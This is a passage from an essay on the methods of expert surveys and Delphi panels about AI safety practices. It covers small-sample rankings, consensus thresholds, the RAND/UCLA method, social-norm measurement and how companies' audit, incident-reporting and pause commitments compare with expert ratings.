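Averages from small groups of raters tend to be extreme, because one or two unusual ratings can shift them a lot. Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three ratings for importance, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. The low ranks may partly reflect real opinion, since the bottom five of these areas are all theoretical topics and experts may well consider theory less useful against severe harm. But respondents chose whole categories to rate, so the same three people may have rated all five, and one harsh rater could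 have lowered all five averages.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and advised readers to treat the results as directional. Raising the minimum to five or ten would produce steadier rankings but would remove many more areas. Shrinkage keeps them by pulling each average towards the overall average, and pulls harder when there are fewer raters:

adjusted mean = (n × area mean + k × overall mean) / (n + k)

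The overall mean for importance was 3.86, and k is the number of imaginary raters giving that score to add to each area. In principle, k is the variance of ratings within an area divided by the true variance between areas, so it should be large when experts disagree a lot about each area and the areas differ little. With k = 4, the top area's importance becomes (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 3.86)/7 = 4.35.

| Research area | Raters | Published mean | Adjusted mean |
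|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities | 3 | 5.00 | 4.35 |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 3 | 5.00 | 4.35 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.42 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 3 | 2.00 | 3.06 |

Monitoring AI agents now has the highest importance of all 76 areas, because nine people rated it highly instead of three. The gap between the first and fourth rows falls from 0.62 to 0.08. These results depend on k. With k = 1, forecasting would stay ahead of monitoring, 4.72 to 4.59, so a team should estimate k from its data and report the results for other values.

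Bootstrapping, another common way to test a ranking, fails for the areas that most need testing. It involves repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing ratings and measuring how much the average changes. If an area has only three ratings and all are 5s, every sample averages 5.00, so bootstrapping would show no uncertainty even though this result is the least certain in the survey.

A team could sort the 76 areas into three or four broad groups rather than rank them individually, and list separately those with too few ratings to place. A funder choosing between forecasting capabilities and monitoring agents would learn more by asking ten more specialists about both than by comparing their scores of 5.00 and 4.67.

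## Deciding what counts as consensus, and using several rounds

A standards body will want to know which practices the panel agrees on, even when it can see the full distribution of ratings, so the survey team needs a consensus rule, the numerical condition under which a set of ratings counts as agreement. Suppose 20 experts rate the statement that developers should report serious incidents to a regulator. One strongly disagrees, one somewhat disagrees, four are neutral, eight somewhat agree and six strongly agree. With answers scored from 1 to 5, the median is 4.

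| Rule | These ratings | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% agree | 14/20 = 70% | Yes |
| At least 75% agree | 14/20 = 70% | No |
| At least 90% within one point of the median | 18/20 = 90% | Yes |
| More than 60% on the median | 8/20 = 40% | No |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | 5 − 3 = 2 | No |

The interquartile range is the gap between the ratings a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ordered list. A team could use a reasonable rule to justify either announcing consensus or denying it. If one neutral expert had somewhat agreed instead, the ratings would also have passed the 75% rule.

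### Fixing the rule before the data arrive

A team that picks its consensus rule after seeing the ratings can pick the one that favours the practices it hoped to recommend, perhaps without noticing. On a long list, some practices will usually fall close to any threshold. In the 2023 practices survey, 72.5% agreed that labs should notify a state actor before deployment, so that practice would count as consensus at a 70% threshold but not at 75%. The team must also specify the denominator. With an 80% threshold, following information security standards fails if all 51 respondents are counted (78% agreed) but passes if only the 44 who gave a rating are counted (91%).

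Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009 and found that 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. Reporting seems to have improved since then, at least in some fields. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of 86 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, found that most defined their consensus criteria, though many left out how feedback worked or when the process would stop.

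Consensus thresholds vary a good deal. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* calls 51–60% agreement weak consensus, 61–94% moderate and 95% or more strong. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a guideline on reporting Delphi studies, kept an item only if at least 75% of its panel chose one of the top two points on a seven-point scale.

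Under the CREDES checklist, which *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, researchers should decide in advance what threshold counts as consensus, what happens to each item in the next round, when the process ends, and what to do about items that never reach consensus. They can state all of this in one paragraph of a preregistration.

### What each rule measures

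The share of experts who agree is the easiest figure to explain, but it doesn't distinguish neutral experts from opponents. A practice can pass a 75% threshold even if the other 25% strongly disagree. Adding a limit on the share who disagree fixes this.

Closeness to the median measures how much the experts agree with each other, regardless of whether they support the practice. If all 20 experts are neutral, the ratings fully meet the criterion even though nobody supports the practice. A band of one point either side of the median is also very wide on a five-point scale, usually covering three of the five answers. When the median is "somewhat agree", only the two "disagree" answers fall outside the band, so "90% within one point" means only that 10% or fewer disagree.

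A median of "neutral" produces odder results. If seven experts somewhat disagree, six are neutral and seven somewhat agree, every rating is within one point of the median, although the practice has as many opponents as supporters. On a nine-point scale, the same band covers only a third of the answer options, so the criterion is much harder to meet.

Requiring a minimum share of experts to choose the median answer rules out that three-way split, but it can be too strict. If 11 experts strongly agree and nine somewhat agree, the whole panel supports the practice, yet only 55% chose the median answer. The rule also has to cover medians that fall between two answers. In 2023, 16 of the 32 ratings for notifying other labs were neutral or lower and 16 were higher, so the median was halfway between "neutral" and "somewhat agree". A one-point band covers only those two answers and contains 23 of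 the 32 ratings.

Measures of spread, such as the interquartile range, share the main weakness of the band, since they don't show which way the panel leans.

Stability means that ratings change little from one round to the next. It helps a team decide when to stop, but a panel that splits ten to ten twice is stable and still divided. A stopping rule can combine stability with support. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* required at least 75% endorsement in two consecutive ratings, and cancelled the remaining rounds once the panel had reached it. Teams should check stability person by person, because three experts switching to "agree" and three switching away leave the total unchanged.

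A survey of safety practices might reasonably count a practice as having consensus if at least 80% of everyone who answered agree and no more than 10% disagree. A practice would be contested if at least 20% were on each side, and unsettled otherwise. By this rule, third-party audits would have counted as consensus in 2023, and notifying a state actor would have been unsettled. These cut-offs are conventions, and a team could defend 75% just as well if it chose that figure beforehand.

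### The RAND/UCLA method and its test for disagreement

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a stricter procedure in the 1980s to judge which medical treatments suit which patients, because clinical trials often didn't cover the particular patient a doctor was treating. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps. Panellists receive a review of the evidence and individually rate each treatment from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). They then meet for a day or two, discuss the ratings with a moderator, and rate every treatment again.

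The second ratings put each treatment into one of three classes:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

A nine-member panel disagrees if at least three people rate the treatment from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Suppose nine experts used this scale to rate a safety practice and answered 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median of 7 alone would make the practice appropriate, but three experts consider it harmful on balance, so the method classifies it as uncertain.

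Disagreement requires at least four people at each end of the scale in panels of 11 to 13, and five in panels of 14 to 16. RAND researchers also wrote a statistical version of this rule for other panel sizes. It tests whether 90% of ratings from similar experts would fall between 1 and 6, or between 4 and 9. The panel counts as disagreeing if both hypotheses are rejected at the 0.10 level. For a panel of 60, that means ten or more people in each outer third of the scale. Scaling up "three out of nine" would require 20 in each, and would overlook a sizeable minority.

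A rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are balanced or that the expert can't judge, so a safety survey should include a separate "I don't know" option.

The meeting is supposed to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, and Fitch and colleagues stress that moderators should not push the panel towards consensus. Panellists can also rewrite the list. In one example, heart specialists found that they thought differently about patients with negative and inconclusive stress tests, so they split the category that covered both. A safety panel might likewise split a statement on audits if some members were thinking of minor updates and others of major releases.

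Meeting in person costs the panel its anonymity, and confident speakers can dominate. (Fitch and colleagues suggest that moderators avoid eye contact with them.)

Some panels then rate whether each appropriate treatment is also necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. Safety researchers could use the same distinction, because an expert may think an audit is worthwhile without thinking it wrong for a company to skip it.

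### A Delphi, round by round

The Delphi method keeps the repeated ratings and removes the meeting. RAND researchers created it in the late 1940s and early 1950s, partly to improve forecasts. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe the usual sequence, which for safety practices would look like this:

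1. In an optional opening round, experts suggest practices in their own words, and the team turns these into statements.
2. Experts rate each statement privately and explain their ratings.
3. The team sends each expert the distribution of ratings, the anonymous explanations and a reminder of their own answer.
4. Experts rate the statements again, and may keep or change their answers.
5. The team repeats the last two steps until the ratings meet the consensus rule, stop changing, or reach a set number of rounds.

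Suppose three of the four neutral experts among the 20 who rated incident reporting had worried that reports would become public. They learn from a colleague's comment that other industries keep such reports confidential, and they change their ratings to "somewhat agree". Now 85% agree, 90% are still within one point of the median, and the interquartile range is 1. The only rule still not met is "more than 60% on the median", because 55% of the ratings are there.

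### The risk Delphi from September to November 2025

Saeri and colleagues ran one round a month. In September, experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In October they saw histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. In November they did the same with the October results. The comments came with summaries, and a published example is labelled as AI-generated. Busy panellists may well have relied on the summary, so its emphasis could have influenced them.

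The form already contained each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but it also made keeping a rating easier than changing it, so stable ratings are weaker evidence of settled opinion.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The published number of raters per risk ranges from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency). These counts match how many of the original 272 experts claimed expertise in each risk, so fewer people were probably still rating each one in November.

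Saeri and colleagues give three versions of their consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility. All three require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to be on the median, the supplement requires more than 50%, and the figure captions omit this condition. The revised ratings on incident reporting, with 55% on the median, would fail the first version and pass the other two. The researchers added the extra condition because they thought a rule that counted an even split across three answers as consensus was too lenient. Since the captions explain which results the figures mark as consensus, the figures probably use the loosest version.

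The panel judged how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, and agreed most often at the ends of the scale. It reached consensus on 81% of the judgements where the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that gap comes from how medians work. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half the panel chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from ratings scattered across the whole scale. But the one-point band makes consensus harder to reach at the ends of the scale, where it covers only two answers instead of three. The experts probably did find the clear cases easier to agree on.

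### Severity estimates and judgements of responsibility

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues reported averages and deliberately applied no consensus rule. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Five risks stayed above 10% even if companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

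These averages can hide a split. For example, the average would be 20% if a quarter of the experts said 65% and the rest said 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The five highest severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. Each expert could pick up to three top concerns from the full set, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the experts' lists.

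The responsibility ratings are closer to norms. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, on a scale where 5 meant "primarily responsible". Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly received medians of 2 or 3. But the definition of responsibility combined whether a group should lead efforts against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it causes the harm. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 mainly because nobody else can fix the problem.

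Three rounds did not clear up every misunderstanding. When experts considered the welfare of AI systems, some assigned responsibility for harm done to the systems and others for harm done to people. The researchers left that risk out of the main figures. A panel that could rewrite its statements, as in the RAND/UCLA method, might have split the question in two.

### How far the experts moved

The supplement to the risk Delphi quotes experts who changed their minds. After reading other comments, one raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from minimal to high, pointing to how many students and teachers now use AI tools. Another raised their rating of governance bodies to "highly responsible", reasoning that only they can set binding standards. Others refused to change their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by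 my rating."

Saeri and colleagues don't report how many ratings changed, or by how much, so readers can't tell whether the panel reached its consensus through three rounds of exchange or already had it in September. The quotations don't show this either, because the researchers chose them partly for being clear and concrete. An expert who moved to the median without giving a reason would be unlikely to be quoted. The study's data are public, so if they include each round, someone else could count the changes.

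A team can publish a short table that gives, for each item, the share of panellists who agreed in the first and last rounds, the share who changed their answer, and the share of those changes that went towards the median.

### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

Researchers use a policy Delphi to find the range of defensible positions, so they recruit people who are likely to disagree. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to study the future of AI governance in Europe. In spring 2024 they invited 203 policymakers, academics, and staff of think tanks and companies. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both.

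The first questionnaire asked experts to rate how likely and how desirable various developments were, on separate scales. They tended to see the policies they most wanted, such as greater public participation, as less likely. A single agreement rating would have hidden this pattern. The experts largely agreed that keeping AI regulation up to date depends more on enforcement than on its original scope or technical detail.

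Ojanen and colleagues graded agreement above 80% as high, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. With 22 answers, consensus is high if 18 people agree but only medium if 17 do.

In practice, the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a normal Delphi. The researchers referred to general findings from the first round but did not send the full results back, and the second round asked mostly about new, more specific policies. They also let new people join. This suited their aim of collecting many views, but the results can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading a colleague's argument. The researchers saw no systematic difference between the seven new and 12 returning respondents, but with groups this small they could have missed a large one.

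A team studying safety practices could have experts rate desirability and feasibility on separate scales. If experts consider a six-week audit desirable but doubt that any company will accept the delay, a standards body needs to know both opinions.

### Does feedback improve judgement?

The case for feedback is that experts learn from it. Someone may have misread a statement, forgotten an obvious drawback, or never heard of a relevant accident. Anonymity should help, because people can change their answers without embarrassment. Some outside evidence suggests that such panels reach sensible conclusions. Fitch and colleagues cite studies in which physician panels' ratings agreed fairly well with models of cost-effectiveness. But those panels also had a literature review and a meeting, so the comparison doesn't show what feedback contributed.

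People may instead move towards the median just because it is the median. Khodyakov and colleagues report that two or three rounds are enough for most studies. With further rounds, people drop out, and some of those who stay may change their answers just to finish.

No later event can show whether revised "should" ratings were more accurate, so researchers see only that the ratings have moved closer together. Either learning or conformity would produce this result.

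A team could get some evidence of whether the anonymous reasons persuade panel members by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons, and the other half only the histogram. If the people who saw only the histogram move towards the median just as much, the reasons probably aren't what persuades them.

Dropout can produce apparent consensus even if nobody changes an answer. In the original ratings on incident reporting, 14 of 20 experts agreed. If the two opponents and two of the neutral experts leave, agreement rises from 70% to 14/16, or 88%. Those who leave may well be the ones tired of being in the minority. A team should compare the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed, and recalculate the final result with the leavers' last answers included. In the risk Delphi, 58 people did not finish all three rounds, so this check could matter.

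### When one round is enough

One round is enough when the aim is to find out what experts think independently, as in the 2023 practices survey, or when the first answer is clear. With 50 of 51 people in favour of third-party audits, a second round could hardly have raised support. New statements about the details of audits would have been more useful than repeating the original one.

More rounds are worth running when the first one suggests that people lacked information or read the question differently. A quarter of the 2023 panel chose "I don't know" for enterprise risk management, and describing the practice plainly and then asking for a second rating might have turned many of those answers into opinions. More rounds help less when experts understand each other but disagree about questions such as how much power governments should have over companies.

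A team can also send back only the unsettled statements. At 30 seconds per rating, a panelist needs about an hour to rate 40 statements three times. If eight are unsettled after the first round, rating those again takes four minutes, plus the time to read the comments. The team should publish the first-round ratings alongside the final ones, because panelists gave the first-round ratings before seeing the panel's answers.

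## When agreement is evidence of a norm

A norm depends on what people expect companies to do, and what they expect to happen to companies that refuse, as well as on opinions about what companies should do. If 90% of a panel still agree with a practice after several rounds, the researchers know the panellists' opinions, but they don't yet know whether the panellists expect companies to adopt the practice or whether a company that refuses would face any consequences.

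### Opinions and expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri studies why people follow rules that no law enforces. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates three beliefs a person can hold about a rule:

- A personal normative belief is her own opinion about what people should do.
- An empirical expectation is her belief that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule.
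- A normative expectation is her belief that enough of them think she ought to follow it, and may punish her if she doesn't.

In Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm when people prefer to follow it if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. This distinguishes norms from moral convictions, which people would act on whatever others did, and from conventions such as shaking hands or bowing, which people follow as long as they expect others to.

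Bicchieri uses a simple game to show why expectations matter. Applied to AI, it might involve two rival developers that each decide whether to spend three months on an outside audit. The table ranks the outcomes for one of them:

| This company | Its rival | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Audits | Second best | Best |
| Skips | Audits | Best | Third best |
| Audits | Skips | Worst | Worst |
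| Skips | Skips | Third best | Second best |

Without a norm, each company does better by skipping the audit, whatever its rival does. With a norm, a company that skips alone loses customers, staff or its reputation, so its best choice is to do what it expects its rival to do. Both companies may audit or both may skip, and either outcome is stable. In all of these cases, everyone at both companies could strongly agree that developers should commission audits, so a regulator can't tell from a high rating which case applies.

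Opinions and expectations can also conflict. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately dislike a rule, but each sees the others obeying it and assumes that they approve. The same mistake could hide support for a practice. If most engineers at AI companies favoured reporting near misses but each believed that colleagues would think it disloyal, few would speak up.

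Publishing the results of an anonymous survey can correct such a mistake, so a survey may help to create a norm as well as measure opinion. Bicchieri warns that information alone is often not enough. People have to believe that the figures are accurate and that others will change their behavior.

### Drafting the missing questions

A Likert item that begins "developers should" measures a personal normative belief. Bicchieri notes that such beliefs often fail to predict behaviour, and she expects people to follow normative expectations when the two conflict. A team that wants to find a norm therefore has to ask about expectations too. For incident reporting, it could ask:

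| What the question measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal belief | Should a developer report a serious safety incident to a government agency within 15 days, even if no outsider has noticed it? | Yes, no, don't know |
| Empirical expectation | How many of the nine largest developers would report such an incident today? | 0 to 9 |
| Normative expectation | Out of every 100 people on this panel, how many will answer "yes" to the first question? | 0 to 100 |
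| Expected punishment | If a developer hid such an incident and people found out, what would most of your colleagues do? | Nothing, complain privately, criticise it publicly, refuse to work with it |
| Conditional preference | If you ran a developer, would you report the incident if most rivals did and your field expected it? And if neither were true? | Yes or no to each |

Suppose that 54 of 60 experts answer "yes" to the first question, but their median guesses are that only 55 in 100 colleagues will do so and that three of the nine developers would report. The panel strongly supports reporting but badly underestimates its own support. Suppose also that 50 experts would report if rivals did and the field expected it, and that 24 of those would report even if rivals didn't and the field didn't expect it. The other 26 would change their behaviour with their expectations, which is the pattern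 Bicchieri looks for. A fuller version would vary rivals' conduct and the field's opinion separately to show which matters more.

Researchers can check the guesses from the third question as soon as the survey closes, because they know how many people said "yes".

### Paying people to match one another

Survey respondents who are asked what their colleagues think lose nothing by giving their own opinion instead, or an answer that makes their field look good. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber dealt with this by paying people to predict what others would answer.

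The researchers recruited 199 people and described situations in which someone had to choose among several actions. Participants rated each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, the researchers picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. A participant who privately approved of an action but expected others to condemn it therefore had a financial reason to condemn it too. The researchers left out a neutral option because participants might all have chosen it just to match one another.

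In one situation, a person had $10 and could give some of it to a stranger who had nothing. In another, both had $5, and the first person could give money or take it. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Leaving the first person with $6 and the stranger with $4 averaged 0.14 when it required giving $4, but −0.09 when it required taking $1. People judged the same outcome differently depending on the action that led to it.

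The researchers then used these scores to predict what other people would do with real money. They assumed that the value of an action to a person is

value = value of the money + γ × appropriateness

where γ measures how much the person cares about following norms. Across several experiments, people seemed willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. This link to behaviour is what the 2023 practices survey lacks.

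A safety panel could rate the release of a model with no outside test, after a test by a firm that the developer chose, or after an accredited auditor has published its findings. If 80% call the first "very inappropriate", the field has a fairly clear norm against it. For the second, the ratings might be 35% very inappropriate, 30% somewhat inappropriate, 25% somewhat appropriate and 10% very appropriate. The mean would be −0.27 on an evenly spaced scale from −1 to 1, but the answers are so scattered that a standards body should conclude that the field has no settled view.

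The method has its own problems when the respondents are experts. Small payments may not interest them, though a donation to a charity of their choice might. If everyone in the field has read that 98% of a panel supported third-party audits, respondents may match one another's answers by remembering that figure. The method also measures what people think the group approves of, and the group may be wrong about whether a practice reduces risk.

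Researchers must also decide whose answers respondents should try to match. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) studied tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries. Some participants tried to match another person at their university, and others tried to match someone chosen by place of birth. A survey could likewise ask AI researchers to match "staff at frontier developers" or "people who work on AI policy". If the two sets of answers differ, there are two norms, and an average would describe neither.

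A person's own stake in the answer may matter less. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected ratings for a money-sharing game from givers, receivers and uninvolved people, and found that the norms were stable across these roles. This is encouraging for panels that mix company staff and outsiders, although a delayed product launch costs far more than the few dollars at stake in the game.

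### What the Unjournal evaluators objected to

The first evaluator for The Unjournal doubted how far the 2023 results could support claims about real companies, because the statements mostly measure agreement in principle and don't make respondents face the trade-offs of governing a company. The Unjournal's abstract of that evaluation warns against treating such agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice.

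This objection is serious because norms matter most when they are burdensome to follow. A company doesn't need a norm to run a cheap test that also improves its product, and nobody asked the 2023 panel whether it would still want an expensive test.

The evaluators also objected to Schuett and colleagues' conclusion that their findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management, particularly their risk governance (who in a company oversees risk and who checks their work). One evaluator replied that a reader can agree with this and still find it hard to see how it follows from the results.

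Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Experts agree that labs should have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team.
2. Labs don't have them.
3. Having them would reduce risk enough to justify the cost.

The ratings support only the first step, and not very strongly. The three practices had means of 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3, compared with an average of 1.39 for all 50 practices. Company-wide risk management, which Schuett and colleagues also recommended, had a mean of only 1.0. For the second step, they reported that labs did not seem to have any of the three structures, judging by public information. They gave no evidence for the third step. The evaluator is therefore right that the ratings alone aren't enough to reach the conclusion, although the paper does offer some support beyond them.

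Later evidence strengthens the second step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. But the researchers note that many of their criteria include practices that the 2023 panel supported, so the scores aren't independent evidence that the panel picked the right practices.

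Schuett and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that broad principles come first and details later. They describe the ratings as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the "why", "how" and "when" still open to debate. This is a sensible way to decide what a field should work on next, but a weaker basis for calling something a best practice, because support for an idea such as pausing the development of dangerous models can disappear once someone specifies the details.

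### Five practices and what companies do now

Two assessments help compare the 2023 opinions with companies' later conduct. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what companies had written down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and company survey responses up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, and Anthropic got the highest, a C+. Two of the seven, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the 2023 survey.

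| Practice | Mean in 2023 | What companies do or promise | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 1.8 | Anthropic has committed to them. The Index recommends independent auditing at Google DeepMind and Meta. | California has passed laws on evaluators. A federal audit requirement was still a bill in September 2026. |
| Incident reporting | 1.7 | The Index urges OpenAI to commit to telling authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. | The EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to public authorities. |
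| Pausing if a model is dangerous | 1.6 | Four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. | California can fine a developer that breaks its own published policy. |
| Treating internal use like a public release | 1.0 | Google DeepMind's policy now covers internal use. The Index urges OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use, not after. | California requires large developers to publish how they manage risks from internal use. |
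| Notifying other labs before release | 0.4 | No Index indicator covers it. | Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires it. |

The ratings don't predict this pattern very well. Treating internal use like a public release had the sixth-lowest mean rating of the 50 practices, yet California's 2025 law, SB 53, already covers part of it. Pausing had much more support, but companies have moved away from it.

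The words "sufficiently dangerous" left the 2023 panel room for interpretation, and most companies kept similar room when they wrote their policies on pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and often didn't make clear who had the final decision. The Future of Life Institute then reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

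In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but none of the companies committed to going first. According to the Index, every such call applied only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify.

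In Bicchieri's terms, the companies have a conditional preference without the empirical expectation that would activate it. They may sincerely want a joint pause, as many lab staff on the 2023 panel may have. But each expects the others to continue, so the norm doesn't affect what they do. Asking the 2023 panel "would you pause if your rivals did not?" would have revealed this problem.

The law now covers part of the incident reporting that the panel endorsed, though the 2023 statement also included near misses and reports to other labs. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither law requires developers to report incidents to other labs. It is harder to establish whether companies comply, because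 outsiders can't easily count unreported incidents.

The low ratings for notifying other labs are consistent with the lack of any visible rule to do so, but labs could notify each other privately without leaving a public trace. The Index's graders didn't assess this practice, so the Index doesn't show whether companies follow it.

Written policies are also only a rough guide to behaviour. A company can follow a practice without publishing it, or publish a promise and break it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a policy says only that the company "may consider" a pause, a violation would be hard to prove.

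### Why adoption doesn't vindicate a survey

When a company adopts a practice that a panel endorsed, the survey may not have influenced the decision. Crediting the survey would have been especially risky in 2023, because some statements came from the labs' own plans. If OpenAI later commissioned a third-party audit, its existing plan would explain both the audit and the statement in the survey.

Other influences included the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, after which twelve companies published safety policies, and later laws in the EU and California, which gave them further reasons to do so. Some practices spread without being rated. One 2023 respondent suggested that labs should track how well their models can automate AI research, but the researchers never asked the panel to rate this. By 2026, the Index was praising Anthropic's tests of such abilities and criticising xAI for having no data on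 them.

A better test would compare practices that were equally common and cheap in 2023 but that the panel rated differently. If the highly rated ones spread much faster, the survey might have helped, or the panel might simply have been good at predicting where the field was going. Documents can sometimes help distinguish these explanations. Stelling and colleagues cite the 2023 survey when they explain their criteria, so it influenced how outsiders score companies. Comparable evidence about a company would be board minutes showing that directors discussed the ratings and then hired a chief risk officer.

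Even if a survey did cause companies to adopt a practice, that wouldn't prove the practice works. Comparing harm at companies that have and haven't adopted it could mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. The companies with the best grades in the Index also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage. These companies might have more serious incidents than a smaller company with no audits, even if every audit helped. Evidence that audits work has to come from the audits themselves, for example from auditors' records of which dangerous flaws they found, whether the developer already knew about them, and what it changed before release.

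### Whose agreement makes a norm legitimate

A group can have a strong norm that it ought to abandon. Bicchieri gives the example of honour killing, which families may carry out because their community expects it and will shun them if they refuse. So even conclusive evidence that AI specialists share a norm does not show whether other people have reason to accept it.

Experts know more than the public about what an auditor can detect and how long a test takes, so they have a good claim to decide those parts of a safety practice. They have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept in return for faster progress. A statement such as "developers should pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" involves both technical knowledge and a judgment about acceptable risk, since "sufficiently" depends partly on how much risk is tolerable.

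In a 2023 survey, only a small majority agreed that labs should notify parties whom a powerful model will harm. The mean agreement score was 1.3 among respondents from civil society and 0.8 among both academics and lab staff, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not try to recruit the people who would receive such a notice. By 2026, families were suing OpenAI and Google over claims that chatbots had encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. These families' views on what companies should disclose, and when, may differ a lot from those of a panel of AI specialists.

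Schuett and colleagues wanted the process to involve many different groups, and two of their respondents went further. One suggested that labs take part in citizens' assemblies on questions such as how much risk is acceptable, and the other suggested that the public and civil society help decide which risks count.

Adding a few affected people to an expert panel would do little, because the experts would outvote them. Suppose 50 of 51 experts agree that developers may release a model whenever its benefits to society outweigh its risks, and 12 people who have suffered harm from AI all disagree. Agreement across the combined panel is still 50/63, or 79%. Surveying the groups separately and publishing both results would be better. A survey team could ask experts how much a practice would reduce a risk and what it would cost. It could then give those estimates to a randomly selected group of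 citizens and to people with direct experience of harm, and ask both groups what they would accept.

Asking the public takes time and money, and people may misunderstand a technical estimate or defer to the experts who explain it. Their support wouldn't show that a practice works either. But a regulator that wants to impose risks or costs on people has a stronger case if it has asked them.

### Reporting exactly what people answered

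Small changes of wording can turn a result into a different claim. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that each description was the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

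As Bouchard pointed out on 20 November 2025, a forecast of how many people will choose an answer is not a probability that the answer is true. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should forecast that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Another expert might also expect 90% to recognise rapid progress, but put its chance at 10% and expect 19% to choose "rapid" if it doesn't happen. His forecast would also be about 26%.

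By 2 December the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording is clumsier but matches the question the experts answered. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the question because it lets the researchers reward accurate forecasts. He also agreed that the results needed the qualification "best matching", since respondents had to choose the closest of three scenarios and could not reject them all.

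The same confusion could easily arise with safety practices. "Experts expect 60% of their colleagues to support audits" describes an expectation, and "60% of experts support audits" describes opinions. A team that asks both kinds of question needs to keep them apart in its tables, its press release and its summary for policymakers. A few rules would prevent most mistakes:

- Print the full statement beside the percentage, including words such as "appropriate" and "powerful".
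- Give the number of people as well as the percentage, say how the team counted "I don't know", and describe who was on the panel and when they answered.
- Say whether the question was about respondents' own opinions, what companies do, or what respondents think others believe.
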